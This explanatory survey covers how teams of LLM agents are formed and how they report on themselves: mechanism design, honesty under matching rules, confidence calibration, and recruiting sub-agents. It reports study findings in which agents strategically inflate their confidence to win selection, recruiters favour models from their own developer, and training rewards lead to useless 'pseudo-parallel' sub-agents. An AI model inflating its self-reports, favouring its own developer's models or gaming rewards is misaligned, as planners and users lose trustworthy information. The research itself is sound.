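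Finding an honest expert could earn a customer an extra 48 over 16 rounds. A customer that pays 3 to an expert that always gives the cheap treatment earns 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 per round on average. An honest expert could charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, making a profit of 1 either way and leaving the customer with 10 − 5 = 5 per round on average.

Being able to recognise experts made little difference and had no consistent effect on total welfare. It often slightly reduced overcharging and the use of cheap treatments for big problems, but increased the use of expensive treatments for small ones. Customers looked mainly for low prices and gave little thought to whether those prices encouraged the expert to cheat. The experts' instructions mattered far more. Experts with no special instructions kept trying to cheat, while those told to value fairness or efficiency rarely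 did.

The design may partly explain this result. All the agents knew which round was the last, so a selfish expert had no reason to protect its reputation in that round. Customers who expected this would ignore reputation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But reputation had more consistent benefits in similar experiments with people, so the fixed ending probably doesn't fully explain the result. Customers also learned only from their own purchases. A shared record like the one in Peleteiro and colleagues' market would give LLM agents much more evidence about each partner, and might have a larger effect.

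## Can a planner trust what agents report about themselves?

A planner that knows little about the agents can ask them what they can do, what the work would cost them and whom they want to work with, and apply a fixed rule to the answers. *A Rotating Proposer Mechanism for Team Formation* (Lou, Hajaj and Vorobeychik, 2022) defines such a rule, called a mechanism, as a function that turns every agent's reported preferences into a partition of the agents into teams. The method is partly exogenous, because the planner computes the teams, and partly endogenous, because the teams depend on the agents' wishes. It can go wrong if agents lie to get a better result or are honest but mistaken about themselves.

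### How a second price removes the reason to lie

Suppose agents A and B bid for one place in a team. The work would cost A 4 and B 7. The planner hires the lower bidder and pays it what it bid. If A bids its true cost, it makes no profit. If B bids 7, A can bid 6.90, still win and make a profit of 2.90. But to bid this way, A has to guess B's cost. If it guesses too high and bids 8, B gets the place and the work costs 3 more than necessary.

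Now suppose the planner still hires the lower bidder but pays it the other agent's bid. If B bids its true cost of 7, A is paid 7 for any bid below that. A therefore gains nothing by overstating its cost, and if it bids above 7 it loses the job and a profit of 3. If A bids its true cost of 4, B can win only by bidding below 4, and would then be paid 4 for work that costs it 7. Neither agent can gain by lying, whatever the other bids.

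A mechanism is truthful if honesty is every agent's best strategy regardless of what the others report. *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* (Chen, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) explains when this holds for hiring a team. The selection rule must never let a losing agent win by raising its bid, and each winner must be paid its threshold bid, the highest bid with which it would still have won. An agent's bid then affects whether it is hired but not how much it is paid.

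Under Roger Myerson's revelation principle, cited in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025), a planner loses nothing by considering only mechanisms with an honest equilibrium. For example, if every agent did best under some rule by overstating its cost by 2, the planner could add the 2 itself and get the same outcome from honest reports.

### What honesty costs when hiring a team

The best-known truthful method for teams is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which hires the cheapest team and pays each member its threshold. In the earlier example, D searches, E codes and F translates for a report. Suppose the only alternative is J, who can do everything for 14.

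| Agent | True cost | Payment if all are honest | Payment if D and E bid 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 14 − 3 − 6 = 5 | 14 − 0 − 6 = 8 |
| E | 3 | 14 − 2 − 6 = 6 | 14 − 0 − 6 = 8 |
| F | 6 | 14 − 2 − 3 = 9 | 14 − 0 − 0 = 14 |
| Total | 11 | 20 | 30 |

The planner hires the right team but pays 20 for work that costs 11 and that J would have done for 14. If the report is worth 16, hiring the team creates a welfare gain of 5, but the planner loses 4. The overpayment has no upper limit. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a team of n agents with no costs competes against a single agent with a cost of 1. Each member of the team receives 1, so the planner pays n for work that costs the team nothing.

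For a given selection rule, only the threshold payments give agents a reason to bid truthfully, so a planner that wants to pay less must also change the rule. Chen and colleagues rescale the bids to account for team size before comparing them, which reduces overpayment but means the cheapest team sometimes loses.

A truthful mechanism removes the incentive for one agent to lie alone, but several agents can still gain by lying together, as the last column of the table shows. D's bid does not affect D's own payment, but each unit D cuts from its bid raises E's and F's payments by one. If D and E agree to bid 0, D gains 3, E gains 2 and F gains 5.

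An agent can also collude with itself by posing as several agents. If a single agent could do all three jobs for 11, it would receive 14 under its own name but 20 if it posed as D, E and F. According to *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team*, no mechanism that always hires the cheapest team can prevent this. False identities are a particular worry with software agents, whose owners can often register new ones at little cost.

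### Choosing teammates without payments

Students and colleagues usually join teams without paying one another, so the planner has to make honesty worthwhile without using money. *Mechanism Design for Team Formation* compares several rules for agents that have preferences about their teammates. Under random serial dictatorship, the planner goes through the agents in random order, and each one without a team picks all its teammates from those still available. An agent can't gain by lying, because its report matters only when it is choosing, and it then gets its favourite available team.

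This rule is truthful partly because it ignores the preferences of the agents that get picked. In one of the paper's examples, six agents form two teams of three, and the other five all want A most as a teammate. If B chooses first, it picks A and C, whom it values at 12 in total, but A values its teammates at only 1.

A draft, in which captains take turns picking players, spreads the popular players more evenly but rewards false rankings. Suppose the first captain values P at 10, Q at 9 and R and S at 0, while the second ranks Q first, then R, S and P. The first captain picks one player, the second picks two and the first gets whoever is left. If the first captain starts with P, its true favourite, it loses Q and ends with a total of 10. If it starts with Q, it gets P as well, for a total of 19.

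### Deferred acceptance and the Boston mechanism

Agents sometimes care only about which team they join, and each team has its own ranking of the agents. A planner can then use deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962:

1. Each agent applies to its first choice.
2. Each team provisionally keeps its highest-ranked applicants, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the rest.
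3. Each rejected agent applies to its next choice, which may drop somebody it was keeping to make room.
4. When there are no more applications, the provisional places become final.

Suppose teams X, Y and Z have one place each. Agents K and L both rank them X, Y, Z, while M ranks them Y, X, Z. Team X ranks the agents K, L, M, and Y ranks them L, M, K. Each agent first applies to its top choice, so X keeps K and rejects L, and Y keeps M. L then applies to Y, which drops M for L. M applies to X, is rejected, and joins Z. The result is stable because no agent and team both prefer each other to their current match.

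The Boston mechanism, once used to assign pupils to the city's public schools, makes every acceptance final at once. In the first round, K gets X, M gets Y, and X rejects L. The place in Y is then taken, so L ends up in Z. If L falsely ranks Y first, it gets Y, because Y prefers L to M. If L ranks honestly, it loses a place that deferred acceptance would have given it. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, note that this difference was a key argument for replacing the mechanism in Boston.

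Under deferred acceptance, the side that applies can't gain by lying about its preferences, but the other side sometimes can. Suppose agents K and L apply to X and Y. K prefers X and L prefers Y, but X prefers L and Y prefers K. If everyone is honest, both agents get their first choice. If X falsely declares K unacceptable, K applies to Y, Y drops L for K, and L goes to X, so X gets the agent it prefers. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, recount a theorem by Alvin Roth that no mechanism can guarantee both that the matching is stable and that no participant can gain by lying.

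It is therefore sensible to have the side whose preferences the planner can't check do the applying. For instance, if the teams rank agents by test scores, the agents should apply. But when agents care about who their teammates are, the planner can't separate them into two sides, because every agent is both choosing and being chosen.

### Do language models follow the incentives?

Hoshino and colleagues tested these rules on two 2025 models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents applied for five places, one per agent, in a simulated job market, high-school admission or nursery allocation. The researchers used five sets of preferences and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, setting, preferences and rule. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to find a lie that would win a better place.

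They also tested two other rules. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance gives up some stability to get applicants places they like better, but applicants can sometimes benefit from lying. Top trading cycles lets applicants swap places where they have priority, and honesty is always an applicant's best strategy.

| Rule | Is honesty always best for applicants? | Honest language models | Honest people in earlier experiments |
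|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston mechanism | No | Lowest of the five | Many misreport |

The figures for both kinds of deferred acceptance come from two sets of preferences used in an earlier experiment with people, and the instructions were based on that experiment. The other comparisons with people are rougher.

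On the whole, the models followed the incentives more closely than people do. They were nearly always honest under random serial dictatorship and deferred acceptance. Under the Boston mechanism they often lied, and those that lied generally got a place they liked at least as well as the one they would have got by being honest. People lie under the Boston mechanism too, but other experiments suggest that they often misjudge which lie would help them.

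Top trading cycles is an exception, since Gemini often lied despite having nothing to gain. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, the models were more honest than Hoshino and colleagues had predicted, and those that lied often did worse as a result. GPT-5.2 was less honest in the job market than in the other two settings, although the rules were identical.

Some agents named mechanisms and their best strategies, although neither was in the instructions. They may have been recalling textbook advice, in which case agents might answer less honestly under a newly invented rule for forming teams.

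Weaker models report more honestly when the rules are explained to them. Zhu and colleagues tested four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, as buyers in second-price auctions. All four bid below their true values, by an average of $0.50 to $5.30 for items worth up to $49. Their most common plan was to bid slightly less than the item was worth to keep a profit, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. When ranking schools under deferred acceptance, they put 4.2% of pairs in the wrong order. A short note that "rejections only redirect, never eliminate" reduced this to 0.2%. More capable models were close to honest without help.

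Honest reports and a stable result still don't guarantee the highest total welfare. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (Fan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marriage market with 50 men and 50 women, in which an LLM scored how much each person liked the candidates they met. Each person saw only a few candidates at a time and learned from earlier proposals who was likely to accept. This decentralised search reached an average welfare of 56.01, compared with 54.87 for deferred acceptance with complete rankings. But only deferred acceptance produced a stable matching, in which no two people would both rather be with each other than with their partners.

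The welfare gain is about 2%, and most of it didn't depend on learning who would accept. People who proposed to the candidate they liked best reached a welfare of 55.92. The simulation also gave no one a reason to misstate their preferences, so it doesn't show how well decentralised search would work if people lied.

### When agents misjudge themselves

A truthful mechanism gets agents to report what they believe, but their reports are of little use if those beliefs are wrong. Two studies compared how often coding agents expected to succeed with how often they did. Fradkin and Krishnan asked models for a forecast before they attempted 93 software tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks and had a second agent, running on the same model, judge the finished work.

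| Model | Easier tasks: predicted | Easier tasks: actual | Harder tasks: predicted | Harder tasks: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (coding version on the harder tasks) | 63% | 81% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 61% | 27% |

Claude's estimates were 4 points too low on the easier tasks and 34 points too high on the harder ones. The two sets of predictions aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a planner can't apply the same correction to every task.

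Errors like these can decide who gets the work. In Fradkin and Krishnan's simulated auctions, a model won a task if its bid was below a random price between $0 and $1, and it paid a $2 penalty if it failed. Ignoring the small cost of computation, a model that expects to succeed with probability p breaks even by bidding 2(1 − p)/p. At its average confidence of 0.929, Gemini would bid about $0.15 and win 85% of the time. GPT-5.2, at 0.632, would bid $1.16, above the highest possible price. In the simulations, Gemini won 84.6% of auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although they were equally good at the tasks. The auction was truthful, so neither could have gained by misstating its beliefs.

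Showing each model its own past results raised the six models' average predicted success rate from 73% to 81%, close to the actual rate of 79%. Average profit barely changed, at about $0.08 per task. To bid well, an agent also has to know which tasks it will fail.

Models have some ability to predict which tasks they can do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All of them were overconfident, but most gave higher estimates, on average, for tasks they could do than for tasks they couldn't. In a second experiment, models were offered nine contracts, one at a time, and could accept or decline each. They earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure, and could do about half the tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures to decline about half the contracts,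 and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many and made almost nothing. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so their losses came mainly from errors in those estimates.

Newer models are still overconfident. *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026), a study of agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, found that eight models generally overestimated how much of a task they would complete, even after they had started it. For seven of the eight, confidence matched accuracy less closely late in the task than early on.

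### Exaggeration on top of error

Agents can also exaggerate a belief that was wrong to begin with. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the original error from the exaggeration by recording each agent's confidence before telling it what it stood to gain. Six agents, running on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro models, offered answers to 200 web searches, and the two that reported the highest confidence were selected. When selection was the only reward, agents raised their confidence by an average of 0.218 on a 0-to-1 scale, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection.

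A common remedy is to reward accuracy with a score such as 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that exaggerates its belief by d lowers its expected score by d², so honest reports score best on average. But if an agent believes its chance is 0.60 and the cutoff for selection is 0.66, reporting 0.66 lowers its expected score by only 0.06² = 0.0036. The agent gains by exaggerating if selection is worth more to it than that. In the experiment, 51.6% of agents still crossed the cutoff under such a score.

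The planner can fix this by deducting the value of being selected from the agent's payment, which leaves only the reward for accuracy. When agents had a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report, this deduction reduced crossings from 75.3% to 2.1%. Also charging agents for the value their selection takes from others, as VCG does, reduced crossings to 0.8%. Both methods require the planner to know what selection is worth. When its estimate was off by 5%, the first method led to the same selection as honest reports would have in only about 15% of cases, and the second in 46.5%. Neither method addresses collusion between agents, and the planner may have to pay out more than it takes in.

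### What a planner can use instead

Payments can't correct honest mistakes, and many systems don't pay their agents at all. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) compares open networks of agents to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad. A provider that invests in reliability posts the same description as one that exaggerates, so the investment goes unrewarded. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) adds that choosing agents by the quality they claim sends work to the most dishonest ones, and recommends labelling claims as self-reported or independently confirmed.

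It is less clear how much LLM agents exaggerate when they compete for work. In *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in business systems, competitive bidding made a generalist agent's wording more assertive in 12 of 30 episodes and less assertive in 7. That difference could easily be due to chance. The study nevertheless recommends assigning work by independently assessed expertise, which protects the planner from honest errors as well as lies.

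Two auction designs reduce the need to trust agents' self-reports. *Agora* (2026) replaces each agent's stated confidence with a calibrated figure before calculating the agent's bid. In *IEMAS* (2026), the platform itself predicts each agent's cost and quality.

Correcting agents' average confidence doesn't tell a planner which agent is better. On Kaddour and colleagues' harder tasks, Gemini's forecasts of its success before starting work averaged 99%, while its true success rate was 22%. Replacing every forecast with 22% would still leave a planner with almost no idea which tasks Gemini could do. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, letting agents discuss their confidence made it much better calibrated, but the search results selected using that confidence got worse, with a quality score of 0.364 instead of 0.453.

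A more sceptical prompt can sometimes produce better estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues told the judging agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points. Estimates from Claude and Gemini also seemed to separate good work from bad better, though the differences were not statistically significant. For the GPT model, the instruction lowered all the estimates about equally, and a simple statistical correction based on past results worked better. The bug search cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. Because it is possible only once the work is finished, it can help a planner decide whether to accept an agent's work, but not which agents to put in the team.

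## What happens when one AI agent recruits the others?

In many current systems, an LLM agent both plans the work and takes part in it. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. A main agent reads the task, splits off some subtasks and starts a sub-agent for each. The sub-agents work in parallel, each with its own instructions and a restricted set of tools, and send back only their results. The main agent then finishes the task or starts another wave of sub-agents. Bulky material such as search results stays with the sub-agents, so it doesn't fill up the main agent's context.

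Some recruiters pick from a list of existing agents, while others create new ones. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the main agent creates each sub-agent on the spot by choosing its instructions, background information, tools and underlying model.

LLM recruiters date back to at least 2023. In AgentVerse, a recruiter wrote descriptions of experts suited to the task, and the experts discussed it and acted. If the result fell short in evaluation, the recruiter could change the group and try again. DyLAN, from the same year, gave members some influence over who stayed. Agents rated one another's contributions in a trial run, and the system kept those with the highest combined scores.

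### EvoTeam, step by step

Cao, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTeam*, present a system that keeps a library of teams and revises them as it gains experience. Each team has a roster of candidates and a description of the kind of collaboration it suits. LLMs fill all the roles in the process:

1. A selector looks for a team whose division of work fits the task. A shared topic is not enough.
2. If no team fits, a composer builds a provisional one from the full pool of agents.
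3. A chairman activates some of the candidates on the roster and gives them subtasks. Its prompt asks for "the smallest sufficient team".
4. The members do the work, guided by the team's own rules about what information to pass on. If progress stalls, the chairman can reassign subtasks among them.
5. Afterwards, three "reflectors" review the record. One can change the roster, one revises the team's rules, and one updates the skills that each agent takes with it to other teams.

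In one example, the task was to reorganise wallet-validation code without changing what it did. The system created a team with an analyst to find where the code was used, an implementer to change it and a verifier to check the result. This team entered the library and took on three more programming tasks, gaining members along the way.

The prompt for revising rosters includes a warning against removing a useful member after a single failure. Cao and colleagues illustrate the risk with Meta-Team, an earlier system. After Meta-Team failed a task that involved emailing students, it replaced its notes on one agent with advice to recruit that agent only for tasks that required changes to files or other artifacts. The earlier notes had also covered calendar work, so one failure could keep the agent from being recruited for unrelated tasks.

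Cao and colleagues tested EvoTeam on web research, programming, software maintenance and office-style tasks. Every method ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, and the learning systems practised on separate tasks before the test. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| System | Practice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 47.10 |
| Fixed team | None | 52.08 |
| Meta-Team | Each benchmark separately | 58.30 |
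| EvoTeam | Each benchmark separately | 58.85 |
| Meta-Team | All benchmarks mixed together | 55.55 |
| EvoTeam | All benchmarks mixed together | 59.58 |

EvoTeam scored about half a point higher than Meta-Team when the systems practised on one benchmark at a time, and four points higher when the tasks were mixed. A library of different teams therefore seems most useful when the work varies.

Better recruiting can't explain the whole gain over the fixed team, because EvoTeam also learns rules and skills. After mixed practice, removing the rules about passing on information lowered the web research score from 77 to 67, and removing the library of teams as well lowered it to 61. On the office-style tasks, the same removals lowered the score from 67.1 to 58.3 and then to 55.8. In both cases, the rules contributed more than the library. The tests compare whole systems rather than different memberships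 for the same task, so they don't show whether the chairman activated the right agents or the fewest needed.

### Is a recruited team assigned or self-chosen?

Researchers disagree about whether to call this arrangement exogenous or endogenous. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026), an experiment on how far LLM agents should organise themselves, classes AgentVerse, which has a central recruiter, as exogenous. *Not Birds of a Feather* calls a host agent's choice of partner endogenous and keeps "exogenous" for teams that an experimenter or system designer fixes.

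The two papers distinguish assigned from self-chosen teams differently. Dochkina contrasts structure imposed on a group with structure that emerges from within it, and in AgentVerse one agent organises the rest. *Not Birds of a Feather* contrasts a human designer with an agent, and the host is an agent.

Only the recruiter has a say in who joins the team. In EvoTeam, for example, a candidate can't decline a job, wait for a better team or veto a colleague, so its team is as fixed as if an outsider had chosen it. The selector and composer are outsiders because they take no part in the work, while the chairman belongs to the team. DyLAN is a mixed case because its members' ratings affect who stays.

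The earlier questions about stability and payment therefore arise mainly when the recruited agents can refuse, for example because they belong to other owners. Otherwise the result depends mostly on the recruiter's judgement.

### Choosing a partner by personality

*Not Birds of a Feather* tested how personality affects an agent's choice of partner. A host running on Claude Haiku 4.5 chose one of six candidates as its partner for a task. The researchers told the host that all six had the same model, abilities, tools, knowledge, speed and cost, and differed only in personality and working style. Five candidates each stood out on one of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the sixth was average on all of them. Each of the five descriptions paired a strength with a drawback, and the researchers shuffled the candidates'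 names and order.

In the first study, the host had no assigned personality. Over 150 trials, it chose the conscientious candidate 68.7% of the time, the open one 22.0% and the neurotic one 9.3%. It never chose the agreeable, extraverted or average candidate.

The host's choice depended heavily on the task. It chose the open candidate in every creative trial, and the conscientious one in at least 90% of the trials in planning, problem solving and combining information. For analytical tasks, it chose the conscientious candidate 60.0% of the time and the neurotic one 36.7%, usually on the grounds that the neurotic one would be vigilant about errors.

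In the second study, the host had one of the five marked personalities. Over 225 trials, it chose a partner of its own type 11.1% of the time. Random choice would give 16.7%, but that is a poor baseline because neutral hosts, which had no personality, never picked some of the types. The table therefore compares each host with the neutral hosts.

| Host's personality | Chose its own type | Neutral hosts chose that type |
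|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 28.9% | 68.7% |
| Open | 24.4% | 22.0% |
| Neurotic | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| Extraverted | 0% | 0% |
| Agreeable | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.1% | 20.0% |

If personality had made no difference, the hosts would have chosen their own type about 45 times. They did so only 25 times, and conscientious hosts account for 18 of the 20 fewer choices. Conscientious hosts often picked a neurotic or open partner instead, typically explaining that the partner would add something they lacked. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that hosts prefer similar partners, and its evidence that hosts avoid similar partners comes mostly from the conscientious ones.

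The researchers call the choices miscalibrated because agreeableness is among the personality traits most closely linked to performance in human teams. But that link is modest, and it was weaker in a 2024 review than in one from 2006. It may not hold for copies of one model with different prompts. The experiment did not measure how well the chosen pairs worked together, so the host's choices may have been good.

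The wording of the descriptions may also explain some of the results. The conscientious candidate "reliably finishes what it starts", which sounds like a statement about ability, even though the prompt says the candidates are equally capable. The agreeable candidate was described as reluctant to disagree even when disagreement might be useful. The choices might have been different with other wording, a different model or a chance to watch the candidates work.

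Even so, habits like these could shape real teams without showing up in most tests. Earlier studies of personality in LLM teams typically fixed the members in advance, so no recruiter chose them. Suppose such a study finds that teams with an agreeable member solve 80% of tasks and other teams solve 70%. If the recruiter in a real product never picks an agreeable agent, the product's users only get teams that solve 70%, and no one could have predicted that from the study.

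### How many agents to recruit

A recruiter also has to decide when another agent is worth its cost. *AOrchestra* states its aim as a weighted sum of the kind described earlier, which sets expected success against cost. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-RSI*, describe a system in which a leader picks profiles for a fixed number of AI researchers. Their stated aim is the best expected result within a budget, but they explain that this formula "defines a comparison rather than a runtime optimizer". The leader chooses by its own reading of the task. EvoTeam's chairman is told to keep the team small but has to judge for itself what is sufficient.

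When the instructions attach no penalty to extra agents, the number recruited depends largely on the model's default tendencies. Ding and colleagues gave eight models 166 office-style tasks. Annotators had judged that the main agent could handle 77 of them efficiently alone and should use sub-agents for the other 89. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Recruited when it wasn't needed | Didn't recruit when it was |
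|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% |

The list of available sub-agents mattered as much as the model. With three general-purpose sub-agents available, DeepSeek-V4-Flash recruited unnecessarily in 9.0% of cases. When specialists such as a financial analyst and a report builder replaced two of them, this rose to 57.1%, but the model failed to recruit for fewer of the tasks that needed sub-agents (16.8%, down from 52.8%).

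With sub-agents available, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4.20 more per task than when working alone and succeeded less often, so using them wasn't worthwhile, whatever the value of a solved task. Qwen 3.8 Max cost $1.00 more per task and its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, which is worthwhile if a solved task is worth more than about $9.80. Kimi K3's success rate rose by the same amount, and its cost fell by $0.40 per task.

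Recruitment doesn't explain all of these gains. Ding and colleagues counted 625 cases in which a run did better with sub-agents available than without them, but in 305 of these the main agent had recruited none. The annotators' judgements are also an imperfect standard. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given their plans to follow, it succeeded about as often as a single agent and took about 13% fewer steps, but it cost roughly three times as much. The annotators had looked for chances to work in parallel rather than ways to reduce cost.

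Models also differ widely in how often they recruit sub-agents for accounting tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 started sub-agents in 89% of its runs, averaging 4.9 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 did so in only 12% to 13%. Fable scored 0.8 points lower than it did in a simpler set-up without sub-agents. Of the eight models tested both ways, only Grok 4.5 clearly did better with sub-agents. Benchek and colleagues therefore attribute heavy recruiting to the models' preferences rather than to any gain in performance.

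Other agents recruit too little, or not at all. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) allowed agents running in Codex and Claude Code to use sub-agents while they built a server for running AI models. Neither agent started one, and GPT-6.1 Sol kept reminding itself not to unless explicitly asked. When the researchers required it to delegate at least five subtasks to sub-agents, its main agent kept all the work on the graphics processors for itself and spent about 28% of its tool calls on coordination. It completed 8 full-length test runs, compared with 21 when it worked alone.

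Requiring an agent to recruit others can also help. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewed files that contained planted defects. Agents that had to use sub-agents reported 69.6% of the defects, while agents that had to work alone reported 49.9%. The likely reason is that the teams read more of the material.

The difference probably lies in how easily the work divides, as with the financial analysis and Minecraft tasks described earlier. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that sub-agents tended to help on other long tasks if the parts of the work had few links between them. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found only a small gain on randomly chosen coding tasks, at several times the cost.

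Recruiters adjust the number of agents to the task to some extent. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) reports that coding agents generally create more sub-agents for harder tasks. But hard tasks don't always divide well among agents, so difficulty is an unreliable guide to how many will help.

Training can make over-recruiting worse. If developers reward a model for working in parallel, it can learn to start sub-agents that do nothing useful, a failure that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls pseudo-parallelism. The developers of the Kimi models combined rewards for the result, for parallel work and for finishing. They reduced the last two to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the result.

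### Favouring certain agents

Recruiters may also favour models from their own developer. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let each of 11 models pass subtasks to any of the other ten. GPT-5.5 chose another OpenAI model 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the other DeepSeek model 1.85 times as often, but these figures come from only 52 and 27 choices. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made far more choices, and picked models from their own developers about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose other Google models less often than chance. Comparison with chance can't prove bias, because a model from the same developer is sometimes the best one for the subtask.

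Gao and colleagues also checked how often the recruiters picked the model with the best record on the skill they needed. When they saw only names, they did so 14.2% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random choice among ten. When they could look up each model's record, the figure rose to 29.5%. When similar information was in the prompt from the start, the figure was lower, at 7.5% to 20.8% depending on how the researchers wrote that information.

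Average task scores hardly changed under any of these conditions, partly because the models rarely delegated, averaging at most 0.41 calls per task. A test that recorded only scores would therefore have missed a doubling in how often the recruiters made the best choice. That difference could matter much more in a system that delegates constantly.

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao et al., 2025) reports two habits in models that were prompted to manage other models. GPT-5 sent most of its calls to GPT-5-mini, which the paper interprets as favouring a related model. GPT-5-mini is also cheaper, which could explain part of that habit. Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5, which the paper interprets as a tendency to use the strongest option regardless of cost.

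Su and colleagues then trained a small model to choose which models and tools to call. A failed run received no reward, while the reward for a successful run also depended on its cost, its duration and the user's preferences about tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, the trained model scored 37.1% with the help of the models and tools it called, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient.

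Recruiters with the same preferences can all choose the same agent at once. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which LLM agents choose carriers. The agents had the same preferences, so in every experiment they crowded onto a single carrier on the first day. Capacity limits spread the work out within days and gave newcomers a chance to get some. Crowding got worse when the agents were shown more candidates and eased when they were told each carrier's capacity.

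## Do assigned or self-organised teams do better?

In most experiments on self-organised teams of language models, the researchers fix the membership and the agents decide other things, such as which role to take or how far to trust one another's answers. Most experiments that vary how teammates are chosen have used people.

### Choosing roles

The largest of these experiments is Dochkina's, with about 20,800 configurations, eight models and groups of up to 256 agents. It has four main protocols, or sets of rules for working together:

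- Coordinator: one agent studies the task and assigns roles to the others, which then all work at the same time.
- Sequential: the agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of everyone before it, then picks a role for itself or abstains.
- Broadcast: the agents all announce the roles they intend to take, read one another's announcements and then decide.
- Shared: the agents can look up who took which role in earlier tasks, and all decide at once without consulting one another.

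A separate LLM graded each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. The quality score is the total divided by 16, so it runs from 0.25 to 1. The pilot used eight agents on GPT-4.1-mini, and the main test used 16 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Protocol | Who sets the roles | Agents see finished work | Pilot | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent | No | 0.640 | 0.767 |
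| Sequential | Each agent | Yes | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | Each agent | No | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | Each agent | No | 0.503 | not reported |

In the main test, the sequential protocol beat the coordinator by 14%, or 1.7 points out of 16, which is less than half a grade on each criterion. With two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, the gain was about 12%. Dochkina concludes that agents do best with a little structure (the fixed order) and a free choice of roles, and advises developers to give agents a mission instead of assigned roles.

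The pilot scores don't support that advice. Among the three protocols that kept agents from seeing finished work, the one with assigned roles scored highest, at 0.640 against about 0.51 for the others. Among the three protocols that let agents choose their own roles, the one that showed them finished work scored highest by far, at 0.724. These figures suggest that seeing finished work helped and choosing roles did not. In explaining the result, Dochkina also stresses the value of seeing what earlier agents did.

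Nobody can tell how much of the 14% comes from the freedom to choose roles and how much from the information agents get by reading finished work, because none of the four main protocols separates the two. A fifth protocol would separate them if agents took turns and read the finished work, as in the sequential protocol, but a coordinator assigned their roles.

In a separate test with eight agents, Dochkina compared self-chosen roles with fixed ones. Free choice raised Claude's score from 0.574 to 0.594 (3.5%) and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519 (9.6%). Yet GLM-5 gained 12.2% under the sequential protocol, where it also chose its own roles. Either something else in that protocol more than offset the loss, or the different team sizes explain the discrepancy.

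In Dochkina's interpretation, self-organisation works only above a certain level of capability, and GLM-5 falls below it. This may be true, but one model on each side is weak evidence for a threshold, and the paper elsewhere counts GLM-5 among the strong models. It also reports that models below the threshold abstain too often, but GLM-5 abstained only 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Claude.

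These agents' only say over membership is the right to abstain. They can't choose or reject colleagues. In very large groups, many agents abstained. With 256 agents, about 45% were idle, and the group's work was no better than that of 64 agents. Even with so many abstaining, the larger group cost 4.6 times as much.

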